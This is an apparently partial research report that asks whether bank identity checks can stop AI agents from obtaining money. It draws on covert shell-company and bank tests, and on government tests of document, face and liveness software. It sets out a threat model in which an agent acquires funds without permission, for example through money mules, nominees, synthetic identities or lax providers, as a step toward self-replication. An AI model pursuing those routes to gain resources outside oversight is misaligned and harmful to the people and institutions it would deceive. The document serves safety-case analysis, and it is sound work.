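# Synthetic identity fraud, money mules and the reliability of financial identity checks as a limit on AI agents

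## What financial identity checks do and why they are cited as a limit on AI agents

Banks and other financial firms use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, when the customer opens an account and afterwards. The checks are part of wider anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require firms to identify customers, monitor their transactions and report suspicions to the authorities. Governments impose these rules because people who make money from fraud, drugs or corruption need to store and move it, and an account that can be traced to a named person is a risk to them.

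Financial identity checks now also interest people who study the risks of AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents browse websites, write and run code, and increasingly pay for things. Researchers want to know whether an agent could obtain money and spend it without anyone's permission, since money buys computing power, services and human help. One common answer is that it could not, because a bank would require proof of identity. That answer depends on how well the checks work, and the longest record of their performance comes from cases of fraud by humans.

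### The legal bases

The international standard is a set of Recommendations that the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, adopted in February 2012 and last amended in June 2026. Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence, which means identifying customers and understanding what they want an account for. FATF (2012) explains that countries apply the standard through measures fitted to their own legal and financial systems, so a bank answers to national law and the details vary. Amendments of February 2025 also require countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where the risk is low. The same bank may therefore properly check one applicant closely and another lightly, so there is no single strength of check to measure.

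The central text in the United States is the customer identification rule, which eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* reproduces as it stood in July 2026. The British equivalent is regulation 28 of the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, *Customer due diligence measures* (2017). *What due diligence measures are required*, a handbook page from the tax authority HM Revenue and Customs, summarises its core requirements: a business must identify the customer, confirm the identity with documents, and assess the purpose of the relationship. In May 2024 the European Union passed a single regulation, published on EUR-Lex, the Union's law database. From 10 July 2027 it will apply to most firms, in place of a directive that each member state had turned into its own law.

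### The life of an account

Before opening an account, a US bank must normally obtain the customer's name, date of birth, street address and an identification number, which is a taxpayer number for a US person but can be a passport number for a foreigner. The EU list is longer and includes place of birth and nationality.

Because a claimed name and number prove little, banks must also verify the customer's identity. US banks may rely on documents, typically an unexpired driving licence or passport with a photograph, on other methods such as comparing the applicant's details with a credit bureau's records, or on both. They need only form "a reasonable belief" that they know the customer's true identity, and they may finish verification within a reasonable time after the account opens. The EU regulation is stricter on timing. Banks must normally verify identity before the relationship begins,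 and a bank that opens an account early must block transactions until it has finished. When customers apply from a phone or computer, firms commonly ask for a picture of the document and a video of the face, with a liveness check to test that the face belongs to a living person who is present. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, has stressed in guidance with other agencies that the four basic details are a minimum and that customer identification is only one part of a bank's AML programme.

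Checking a company also means identifying the people behind it, because a certificate of incorporation shows that the company exists but very little about who runs it. This is the attraction of shell companies, which hold assets or accounts but do no real business. EU firms must therefore identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. They must compare what they learn with a central register and report most discrepancies within 14 days. If a firm has tried everything and found no owner, or doubts the one it found, the regulation requires it to record this and identify the company's senior managers instead. An account can therefore operate lawfully with a manager identified in place of an owner. The US identification rule is narrower. It calls for information about people with authority or control over a company's account only when the bank cannot otherwise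 verify the company. A separate US rule on AML programmes, also in eCFR, adds beneficial owners to the customer information that banks must maintain.

The firm also compares names with official lists. The US identification rule covers government lists of known or suspected terrorists. EU firms must check whether the customer or beneficial owner is under targeted financial sanctions, and whether a sanctioned person controls a corporate customer or owns more than half of it. EU banks repeat the check whenever the authorities add a name. A firm that has the wrong person on record will screen that person instead of the actual customer.

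Once money moves, the firm begins transaction monitoring, which is automated and human review of payments to find suspicious patterns. Under the EU regulation, the firm asks the customer, where necessary, what the account is for, how much will pass through it and where the money comes from, then looks for payments that do not fit. It must also update its information about the customer, at least every year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. Someone who hands over an account two months after opening it may therefore face no scheduled review for most of those five years, unless the firm learns of a change first.

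When a pattern looks wrong, the firm files a suspicious activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which collects such reports and passes leads to investigators. Secrecy matters enough that the EU regulation directs firms to skip a verification step on a company's managers if it might alert the customer to doubts about ownership. Filing a report does not in itself stop or recover a payment.

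A financial firm can stop payments by refusing a customer or transaction, freezing funds or closing an account. A US bank's procedures should cover when not to open an account, what the customer may do while verification is pending, when to close the account if verification fails, and when to report suspicious activity. An EU firm that cannot complete due diligence must decline the transaction, end the relationship and consider making a report. A freeze holds the money where it is, for example because of a sanctions listing or an investigation.

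### False identities and borrowed ones

These controls can fail in two ways. First, an applicant may use a stolen identity or a synthetic one, which belongs to no real person and which fraudsters often build up over time. Second, the bank's records may be accurate, but someone other than the account holder of record (the person identified as the customer) controls the account. That customer may be a money mule, a person who moves criminal money for others, knowingly or not. They may also have rented or sold the account, or be a nominee who lends their name to a company's paperwork.

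A better identity check helps only against false identities. Even a check with a false acceptance rate (the share of fraudulent applications that pass) of zero would pass a man who applies with his own passport and face but plans to hand over the login for a fee the next week. He should pass, because the check tests whether he is who he claims to be, and he is; the problem arises after the check, when he hands over the login.

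Suppose a criminal who tries a false identity gets a working account with probability p, an attempt to borrow a real person's account succeeds with probability q, and the two are independent. Someone who tries both succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). If p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, values invented for illustration, this is 0.44. Better document and face checks can reduce only p, so even if they cut it to zero, the probability of success is still 0.3. In practice the gain may be smaller, since people stopped by the better checks can put more effort into finding account holders.

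Some duties do aim at control. EU firms must repeat due diligence when they doubt that the person they are dealing with is the customer or someone the customer has authorised. They must also verify anyone who acts for the customer and identify other people for whose benefit a transaction takes place. These duties work if the customer discloses the arrangement or the firm notices it. A mule who has agreed to keep quiet will not disclose it, so detection depends mostly on transaction monitoring.

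An AI agent has no date of birth or passport, so it cannot honestly apply for a bank account in its own name. To use one, it would need a false identity, or the account of a real person or company, with or without the bank's knowledge. Human criminals use the same routes, which is why this report examines human fraud.

### From a bank rule to a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. AI developers have begun to borrow the practice from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One of the simplest arguments a safety case can contain is an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause a given harm even if it tried. The evidence is usually a set of capability tests in which the model fails at something the harm requires. An argument from KYC is roughly that an AI system would need money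 to do serious harm on its own, would need an account to hold or move money, and would need to pass an identity check to get an account; because it cannot pass the check, it cannot do the harm. Here the model may be entirely competent, and the obstacle is the procedures of firms that the developer does not run and has probably never tested. Establishing this claim therefore requires more than testing the model. It also requires evidence about how often the firms' checks fail and whether an AI system could get money without going through those firms.

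Marino and Juels (2025) make a related argument about cryptocurrency in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. They write that ordinary money must generally pass through banks and similar institutions, which lets those institutions and governments monitor or halt transactions and freeze accounts. Cryptocurrency is designed to work without such intermediaries. They argue that access to crypto should itself count as a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that suggests a model could do great harm, because acquiring crypto is nearly the same as acquiring resources. Acquiring resources, in turn, is a step towards a model copying itself onto computers that nobody controls. Their position paper does not measure how well the banks' control works. It also lists several products that let agents spend through existing bank accounts and card networks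 on a consumer's behalf, and does not claim that agents are shut out of ordinary finance.

### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the argument comes from Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. On 9 March 2026 he wrote on the social network X that there would soon be more AI agents than humans making transactions. Asianet Newsable's *AI agents may soon outnumber humans in payments* quotes the next line: "They can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." According to FinTech Weekly's *Brian Armstrong Says AI Agents Cannot Open Bank Accounts* (2026), the reasoning is that agents cannot satisfy KYC requirements, whereas software can generate a wallet from a private key with no identity check. U.Today's *Armstrong* (2026) also reports a forecast by Changpeng Zhao, founder of the rival exchange Binance, that agents will make a million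 times more payments than people, in crypto. Armstrong repeated the bank account line in July, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase CEO Criticizes Crypto Firms' AI Pivots*.

Armstrong was making a case for crypto, and his company sells the alternative to a bank account. Coinbase had launched its Agentic Wallets on 11 February, less than a month before his post. His words fairly describe what happens if a program applies to a bank as itself, but they are no evidence about what happens if it applies as somebody else. The word "own" also overstates an agent's control over the Coinbase product. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a wallet that users give to their agents, with caps on spending per session and limits on transaction size. EconoTimes' *Armstrong Says Agentic Finance Could Shape Finance's Future* reports that Coinbase's service for connecting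 agents to customer accounts also lets the account holder define what the agent may do.

Other sources describe the same barrier without promoting wallets, though some have an interest of their own. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025), a preprint from the company Fewsats, argues that identity and payment systems designed for humans actively impede agents. Its example is an imaginary entrepreneur who must open accounts, enter card details and confirm a code sent to his phone at one service after another. The example shows which steps assume a person, but the paper doesn't test whether an agent could complete them. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, Gorelov agrees that KYC was never meant for nonhuman agents, but he thinks AML obligations might require banks to link every agent to a verified customer. He writes as a consultant to an industry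 in which agents already act inside customers' accounts. On his view, an agent would use its customer's account and would not need to open one.

### Three readings of the claim

"AI agents cannot open bank accounts" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The strongest claim is that an AI cannot hold money at all. That looks right about whom banks accept as customers, but it is already false about who or what can control crypto. A self-held wallet is essentially a private key, and whoever or whatever has the key can move the funds without going through a firm that would ask for a name. Marino and Juels mention an agent called Terminal of Truths that received a wallet containing a novelty token and raised its value to over $1 million by promoting the token. A human set that up, but the identity rules did not prevent it.

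Crypto users usually face identity checks when they convert to or from ordinary money, because regulators place KYC duties on the exchanges that do the conversion. Firms that hold customers' keys have KYC duties too. EU regulation requires crypto firms to carry out full due diligence on one-off transactions of €1,000 or more, and at least to identify and verify the customer for smaller ones. Marino and Juels caution that enforcement is uneven across exchanges and countries. They add that wider use of stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, may reduce the need to convert at all, although issuers can freeze these tokens.

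A weaker reading, and a more plausible one, is that an AI cannot hold or move money without a human's participation. That human could be an owner who openly delegates, a stranger who rents out an account for a fee, or a jobseeker who believes the transfers are part of a real job. The need for such a person is a real barrier if they are scarce and wary, but closer to a running cost if they are easy to find and cheap to pay. If synthetic identities pass checks often enough, the account need not have a human customer at all. Records of human fraud help show how easily people can be recruited and how often synthetic identities pass. Whether a model could present such an identity by itself has to be tested directly, in tests of the kind that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run.

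The most modest reading is that an AI could not move large sums for long without being noticed. This depends on transaction monitoring and hardly at all on identity checks. It cannot be tested without figures for "large" and "long", which those who cite the barrier seldom give. The figures should be based on the harm in question, since a sum that would buy a worrying amount of computing power may or may not attract a bank's attention. Even if the transfers are noticed, the money may be gone before anyone acts on the report. Gorelov also warns that continuous automated transfers can confuse monitoring systems, which banks built to detect abnormal human behaviour, but he offers no data on whether this would lead to more alarms about agents or fewer.

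## Covert tests of company providers and banks

Researchers who pose as customers can measure how often attempts to get past identity checks succeed, because they know how many times they tried. Court files and fraud statistics can't provide that rate because they include only detected cases. Political scientists have run such tests since 2009, first on firms that sell shell companies and later on banks. The results come closer than other evidence to a failure rate for identity checks, though most count what firms offered by email rather than companies formed or accounts opened.

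Shell companies matter here because a company is a legal person and can hold a bank account in its own name. Firms known as corporate service providers file the paperwork, pay the government's fee and often supply stand-in directors. Forming a company takes hours or days and costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. FATF requires that authorities be able to find a company's beneficial owner. When the experiments began, company registers seldom recorded these owners, so finding them depended almost entirely on whether the provider had asked who they were.

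### One shopper, 54 firms

Jason Sharman, then at Griffith University in Australia, ran the first of these tests. In *Shopping for Anonymous Shell Companies* (2010), he describes trying to set up companies without proving his identity and then trying to open bank accounts for them. He approached 54 firms in tax havens and in rich countries, including the United States, according to his later account in Good Authority, *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016). The firms in rich countries were much laxer, and much less likely to insist on an authenticated copy of his passport. A firm in Wyoming offered him an untraceable company with a bank account, and suggested that he also pay to use an employee's Social Security number.

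Sharman's sample of 54 firms is too small for reliable rates by country, but he took the process further than the later, larger studies did. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports that he followed 45 firms to the final step and formed three companies in his own name, in Nevada, Britain and the Seychelles. None of the 45 changed its terms. Providers explained in interviews that mixed messages about documents would lose them business. This consistency is the main reason to take a provider's email offer at face value, but it is evidence only for forming companies, and a bank might well ask for more after its first email.

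### Global Shell Games

For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2011 and 2012. They sent 7,466 emails from 21 invented consultants to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. (Zimmerman's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief for the research network EGAP, gives slightly lower figures of 7,456 emails, 3,771 providers and 180 countries.) Each consultant said he wanted to limit his liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential, and asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he would need. The researchers randomly varied the consultant's nationality, line of work and wording, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the email rather than to the kind of firm that received it.

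Two people coded each reply. A compliant provider asked for a notarised or certified copy of a government-issued photo ID. A partially compliant one asked for some identification but did not require certification, and a non-compliant one asked for none. Providers could also refuse the business or not reply.

Of the replies, 48% did not ask for certified documents, including 22% that asked for no documents at all. A provider that accepts an uncertified passport scan at least has a name on file, but the scan is easier to fake than a certified copy, which would help someone with a false identity. If the provider asks for nothing, the customer doesn't need a fake document. Based on the totals in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022), about 25% of replies asked for certified documents and 27% refused.

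The 22% also combines results from two separate tests, one in the US and one international. Nearly half the providers were American. In the US test, 41.5% of replies asked for no identification, against 16.5% in the international test.

Half the international emails and 77% of the US ones got no answer. These cases are harder to interpret, because some of the providers may have been quietly turning away a customer they distrusted. To check, the researchers wrote to the silent firms again under another name, asking only whether they were still in business and taking customers. More than 90% did not answer this email either, so most of them apparently ignore emails from strangers abroad regardless of what they say.

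### From a failure rate to a number of attempts

Someone looking for an anonymous company needs to find only one lax provider. Let p be the chance that any one provider offers a company without asking for identification. The shopper makes one approach and, with probability 1 − p, has to try again, so the average number of approaches needed, N, satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N. This gives N = 1/p, which Findley, Nielson and Sharman call the "Dodgy Shopping Count". If p is 5%, the shopper needs 20 approaches on average.

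The average number of approaches needed does not give the shopper's chance of succeeding within a given number of tries. If each approach succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n approaches is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, 20 approaches give a 64% chance of success, and 45 give a 90% chance. In the international sample p was 8.4%, so the shopper would need 12 approaches on average and 27 for a 90% chance. These figures count silence as a failed attempt, although an unanswered email takes the sender almost no money or effort. Counting only providers who reply, the average falls to about 6 internationally and between 2 and 3 in the United States.

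It is reasonable to treat attempts as independent when emailing small firms around the world, but not when applying to banks that share fraud registers, because a refusal at one bank can lower the applicant's chances at the next. If every application had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 45 applications would be 90%. If the first had a 5% chance and a register entry then cut every later one to 1%, it would be 39%.

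Shared software can hurt or help an applicant who tries many firms. If 45 firms run the same identity check with the same settings, a given identity passes at all of them or at none. Applying to all 45 then has the same 5% chance of success as applying to one, but a success opens 45 accounts. The average number of accounts is 2.25 with or without the shared software, but with it the applicant usually gets none and occasionally gets all 45. However, if a refusal teaches the applicant something about the software, they can use that knowledge at every other firm that runs it, and p rises with each attempt.

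The formula also leaves out the consequences of a failed attempt. In the email experiment there were almost none, although a few providers threatened to go to the police. A person applying to a bank with a forged document risks more, and may stop well before the forty-fifth attempt.

### Where providers were strict

The shopping count was 7.8 in developed countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens, so an anonymous company was about three times as hard to get in a haven as in a rich country. In eight of the countries where the researchers made at least 25 approaches, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands, the Bahamas and Denmark, no provider offered a company without identification. US incorporation services, excluding law firms, did worse than every country except Kenya.

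Whether developing countries do better than rich ones depends on the measure. Allred and colleagues, who analysed part of the international sample, counted a reply as a failure if it did not ask for certified documents. In developing countries 55.6% of replies failed, against 51.2% in OECD countries (the club of mostly rich economies) and 35.5% in havens. Providers in poorer countries were more likely to ask for some identification, but often did not ask for certified documents. Havens did best on both measures. Allred and colleagues suggest this is because havens depend heavily on the incorporation business and have little power to resist international pressure, so being blacklisted by FATF would hurt them badly.

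FATF ratings would have predicted little of this. FATF grades countries on how well they follow its recommendations, and Allred and colleagues compared those grades with how providers behaved. The grades for two of the three relevant recommendations had no significant relationship with providers' behaviour, and the grade for the third, on company ownership, explained less than 4% of the variation. A country's good rating reflects its laws, so in a safety argument it is weak evidence of what the country's firms will accept. A customer who can choose among providers can also go to the one with the weakest checks rather than an average one.

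Sources report the US compliance figure differently. Findley and colleagues state that 10 of 1,722 US providers asked for notarised documents, but they give the proportion as 0.00058. The correct proportion is 0.0058, or 0.58%. A shorter article in IFC Review by Findley, Nielson and Sharman correctly gives "less than one per cent". Zimmerman's brief gives nine providers, although its own table adds up to ten. It also links the result to posing as a US citizen, but the researchers used that persona only in the international test.

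Even the corrected figure is easy to misread, because most of the 1,722 providers never answered and about half of those that did refused the business. In the US sample, 660 providers replied. Ten asked for certified documents, as the international standard requires, 52 asked for something weaker, 324 refused and 274 offered a company without asking for identification.

### Suspicious customers and extra money

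International rules tell firms to check riskier customers more closely. To test whether firms do this, the researchers compared responses to a consultant from a rich, low-corruption country with responses to two others. One came from a country known for corruption and worked in government procurement. The other was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions of the email mentioned the identification rule, mentioned penalties or, outside the US sample, offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The table shows the share of all approaches that led to an offer without identification, with the shopping count in brackets.

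| Email | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk customer | 8.7% (11.5) | 11.1% (9.0) |
| Signs of corruption | 8.9% (11.3) | 10.1% (9.9) |
| Signs of terrorist financing | 5.4% (18.5) | 5.7% (17.4) |
| Mentions the rule | 9.0% (11.2) | 9.8% (10.2) |
| Mentions penalties (from FATF, or from the tax authority in the US) | 7.6% (13.2) | 7.6% (13.2) |
| Offers extra payment | 6.0% (16.6) | not tested |

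The signs of corruption made almost no difference. The signs of terrorist financing lowered the rate, by roughly half in the United States, but a customer with such obvious warning signs could still expect to get an anonymous company after 17 or 18 emails.

Offering to pay a premium seems to have made some providers less strict without making a fully anonymous company easier to buy. Demands for certified documents fell from 18.9% of approaches to 14.2%, a statistically significant drop, but the report's summary overstates it by saying they "fell precipitously". Offers to supply a company without any identification also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that change could be chance.

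Reminding providers of the rule had no detectable effect, so ignorance was probably not the main problem. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service reduced offers without identification by about a third. Threats worked less well elsewhere. *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), which covered 1,264 firms, found that mentioning legal penalties made firms less likely to reply and less likely to comply. The wording may explain part of this. In the version that Allred and colleagues describe, the customer mentioned penalties but then invited non-compliance by adding that he would rather not disclose personal information.

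### The same emails ten years later

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% of approaches to 10%, so the average number of approaches needed to get one fell from 11 to 10. Demands for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%.

Findley and colleagues put little weight on the small fall in the count. They had searched for providers more thoroughly the second time, and some firms had closed while others had opened, so nobody can say how much of the change comes from the different pool. Still, the repeat makes it hard to believe that a decade of new rules had made anonymous companies much scarcer. The same paper compares an index of countries' laws in 2010 with the first round of emails and finds that stricter law went with stricter practice, but accounted for only about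 a sixth of the differences between countries (r² = 0.17).

### Asking banks for accounts

A shell company is of limited use without a bank account. The rates for company providers do not apply to banks, because many countries barely regulate the providers, while banks have compliance departments and can face fines in the billions. Findley, Nielson and Sharman therefore tested banks directly in *Banking bad?*, published in the American Journal of Political Science.

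According to their conference draft, *Behavioral Institutionalism* (2021), the researchers compiled email addresses for about 5,000 banks and branches from the directory of SWIFT, the network that carries messages for international transfers, and approached each one three times, three months apart. They also wrote to about 7,000 intermediaries that arrange accounts for companies. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* reports that they used 12 entities of their own, in places including New Zealand, Delaware, the Seychelles, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan.

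This time the researchers wrote under their own names, because lying to a bank in writing can be a crime. They wrote on behalf of companies they had legally formed, or in one case were still forming, and one of the researchers was the true owner. The experiment therefore tests whether banks ask who is behind a company, and whether they ask more insistently when the company looks risky, but not whether they would spot an invented person.

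The banks sent 3,532 replies to 15,563 approaches, a response rate of 22.7%. As with the company providers, little can be inferred from silence, because about 75% of banks had already ignored a harmless question that the researchers sent beforehand. A tally in the 2022 paper pools the repeat of Global Shell Games with requests to company providers for bank accounts, and counts 821 non-compliant replies in 18,710 approaches, or about 4%. A table in the same paper puts the share at 7.3%. Neither number is safe to use as the chance that a bank fails to identify an owner.

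The results on risk are clearer. Banks mostly did not react strongly to risky customers, although 116 scholars of international political economy surveyed by the team had expected them to. Banks treated companies from countries with a reputation for corruption much the same as companies from Australia and New Zealand. They more often ignored or refused the Pakistani entities, which represented terrorism risk, and emails stating that the owner would not reveal his identity. But the banks that kept corresponding did not ask these customers for more proof. Companies from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles were less likely than the baseline companies to be asked for the owner's documents.

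The size of the company's business also had no significant effect on whether banks replied, refused or asked for identification, though the emails gave it as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million. Findley and colleagues conclude that banks follow organisational scripts, standard procedures that staff apply to every applicant without weighing up each one. If banks were knowingly taking risks for profit, they should have favoured larger customers.

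Another possible explanation is that the test stopped too early. A bank could send every enquirer the same list of documents and start its risk assessment once they arrive. The warning signs came from FATF's own guidance, so they were not obscure, but an email exchange cannot show what a compliance officer would do with the full file. There is good evidence that risk hardly affects a bank's first response, but weaker evidence on whether it affects the decision to open the account.

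About a third of the replies that asked for identity documents did not say that the documents had to be the owner's, so the company's representative could apparently have sent their own passport instead. Professional nominees may act for hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them, so identifying a nominee may not reveal the owner or any software that makes the company's decisions.

### Invented applicants

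The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tested the federal health insurance marketplace by applying for subsidised cover under fictitious identities. The marketplace approved 11 of 12 fictitious applicants for 2014. In a later round of tests, it approved all four applicants for 2024, and 18 of the 20 submitted for 2025 still had cover in September 2025.

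These rates are far higher than any in the company experiments, and here the approvals were real. However, the marketplace exists to get people insured, and it can grant cover while it waits for documents to settle a discrepancy. US banks can also finish their checks late, but they lose money when a customer turns out to be fake. The samples are also small, and the office designed its applications to probe for weaknesses. The tests show that a large identity system can approve people who do not exist, but they do not give a value of p for banks.

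### Ownership rules since the experiments

Most of the data on company providers was gathered before governments began collecting owners' names themselves. Britain and the European Union introduced new transparency rules in 2015, and registers of beneficial owners followed. The early registers did not verify entries, and Findley and colleagues found a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and a Mr XXXXXX in the British one. They also note that their coding would not capture any benefit from such registers, because it records only whether a provider asks for documents.

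FATF tightened its standard in March 2022, asking countries to hold company ownership information in a register or an equally effective system. That November, the EU's highest court struck down the rule that had opened the EU's registers to the public, which made it harder for outsiders to check them. The new EU regulation will require firms to report discrepancies, but only from July 2027.

The US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and companies began reporting their owners to FinCEN in January 2024. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report. The exemption covers the kind of company that American providers had readily offered to sell without identification.

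Britain, by contrast, has required new company directors and the people who control companies to verify their identity since 18 November 2025, and gave existing ones a year to do so. This should prevent registrations under obviously fake names such as "Mr XXXXXX", and it makes the British results from 2012 a poor guide to what someone could obtain with a false name now. It does less to stop willing nominees.

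## Technical tests of document, face and liveness checks

The emails to company providers and banks showed how many firms ask for identity documents, but not how well firms can spot fakes. When customers apply by phone, firms largely leave that check to software. US government agencies have tested such software with real and fake documents, honest volunteers and impostors. The testers know which is which, so they can count how often the software is wrong about each group.

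### What the software does

A remote check typically begins with the applicant photographing a driving licence or passport. The software reads the details and portrait from the picture, and sometimes also reads a chip in the document, according to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026). It then tests whether the document is authentic, compares the portrait with a selfie, and runs a liveness check on the selfie. A presentation attack is an attempt to fool the liveness check by showing the camera something other than the applicant's live face.

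The reading step can fail, for instance because the photograph is blurred, and the applicant must then try again or give up. The other three steps give answers that can be wrong in two ways. The table's definitions for documents follow *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body.

| Step | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
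|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | Share of fraudulent documents that the software confirms as genuine | Share of genuine documents that it rejects |
| Face match | Share of impostors whose selfie it matches to someone else's portrait | Share of people it fails to match to their own portrait |
| Liveness | Share of presentation attacks that it accepts as a live person | Share of live people that it classes as an attack |

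Firms can lower the false acceptance rate by raising the threshold for acceptance, but this raises the false rejection rate. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) uses s(x) for the software's estimate of the probability that a sample x is genuine. The software accepts the sample if s(x) is at least a threshold τ. The false acceptance rate is Pr(s(x) ≥ τ | attack), and the false rejection rate is Pr(s(x) < τ | genuine).

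Suppose 1,000 honest people and 100 fraudsters apply. With the acceptance threshold τ at 0.5, the software rejects 10 of the honest people and accepts 20 of the fraudsters. Raising τ to 0.8 means the software also rejects applicants who score between 0.5 and 0.8. If those are 40 honest people and 15 fraudsters, false acceptance falls from 20% to 5% and false rejection rises from 1% to 5%. Only software that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors at once, so customers learn very little from a supplier that quotes only one of the rates.

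Adding steps has a similar effect to raising the threshold, because both honest applicants and fraudsters must pass every step. The steps also depend on each other. The face match compares the selfie with the document's portrait, so it may add little once the document check has accepted a fake.

### Document checks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) first tested these steps in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration. In the document track, 12 systems examined 1,000 real state-issued ID cards and 1,000 fakes, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update. DHS never published the detailed results because it did not want to help criminals. Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometric and identity technology centre, told Nextgov that the error rates were "quite large" (*DOGE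 allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy*, 2025). Part of the difficulty is that the security features on a physical licence are not necessarily meant to be checked online.

DHS recommended that buyers choose systems with error rates below 10%, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included that recommendation in its digital identity guidelines. The standard is undemanding, because a system that meets it could still accept almost one fake in ten.

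Most products missed even that standard in DHS's 2025 follow-up, the Remote Identity Validation Rally. Seven systems examined Maryland and California licences and fakes supplied through a DHS forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. One system rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fakes, which is what a low threshold would produce. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a fake had a better chance of passing than a real licence. No choice of threshold explains that result, which shows that the software was bad at telling genuine documents from fakes.

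The best system met the threshold on every measure. The vendor Microblink says its system was the only one to do so, and reports a false acceptance rate of 0.88% and a false rejection rate of 3.15%. DHS anonymised the results, and vendors have reason to identify themselves only if they did well. The public can therefore identify some of the best performers but cannot tell how many banks use the weaker products.

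### Face matching

Matching a selfie to the portrait on a document works much better. In the first DHS programme, 16 systems made over 1,000 comparisons between pictures of the same person and over 500,000 between pictures of different people. Nine matched more than 99% of people to their own documents, while the worst matched nobody. More than half of all errors arose while the software was extracting the portrait from the document, before it compared any faces.

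Ten of the 16 systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time. Impostors from the same demographic group as the person they were impersonating succeeded ten times as often as random ones. In the 2025 rally, the median system's false acceptance rate was 11 times as high for similar impostors, and only seven of 16 systems kept it acceptable, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

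Even so, absolute false match rates can be very low. Shufti, one of the vendors that did well, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 comparisons with similar impostors, or one in 5,000. If every bank used a face matcher this good, face matching would be the strongest part of the check. But three of the 16 systems failed to match more than half of genuine users. A bank using one of those would have to replace it or find a workaround for its customers.

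### Liveness checks

Liveness software's test results fall between those of document and face checks. Active systems ask the applicant to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive ones analyse an ordinary selfie or video. In the first DHS programme, 660 people used six active and 15 passive systems, and the testers made more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of attacks in one category, though the median miss rate for that category was 2%.

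If a system stops all 1,200 attacks in a test, its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as 0.25% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.0025)^1,200 is about 0.05. The result also covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

Honest users had more trouble with the active systems than with the passive ones. The median passive system made no errors with honest users, while the median active system passed 85% of them. The error rate for active systems was 9% for people aged 45 and under and 20% for older people.

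Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of 12 passive systems in the 2025 rally rejected few enough live people to meet the DHS threshold, but only one stopped enough attacks. That system accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of live people. The overall pattern is consistent with vendors setting their products mainly to avoid annoying customers. The most secure active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of live people, just missing the 5% threshold.

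NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) measured how accurately passive software detects presentation attacks in ordinary two-dimensional images. The evaluation covered 82 algorithms, and combining several of them improved detection, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*. For one realistic type of attack, however, only three algorithms rejected fewer than 5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Alice gets high scores for PAD face biometric ID verification*. A higher rejection rate makes a product impractical to use.

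Liveness checks reject more genuine users outside laboratory conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on 634 volunteers, using three phone models. The vendors had set their products to reject 1% of genuine users, and the researchers' benchmark allowed up to 3% on the worst of the three phones. Seven systems met the benchmark in office lighting with staff helping, four when an app took the picture automatically, and one in dim light. Another system rejected nobody in office light but 66% of people in dim light on one of the phones.

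The researchers also fitted a statistical model, which predicts that a typical system's false rejection rate would rise from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in dim light. They did not measure how many attacks the same systems accepted. A bank that turns away one customer in 20 will be tempted to lower the threshold, and if it does, the false acceptance rate measured in the laboratory will no longer apply.

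### Whole checks

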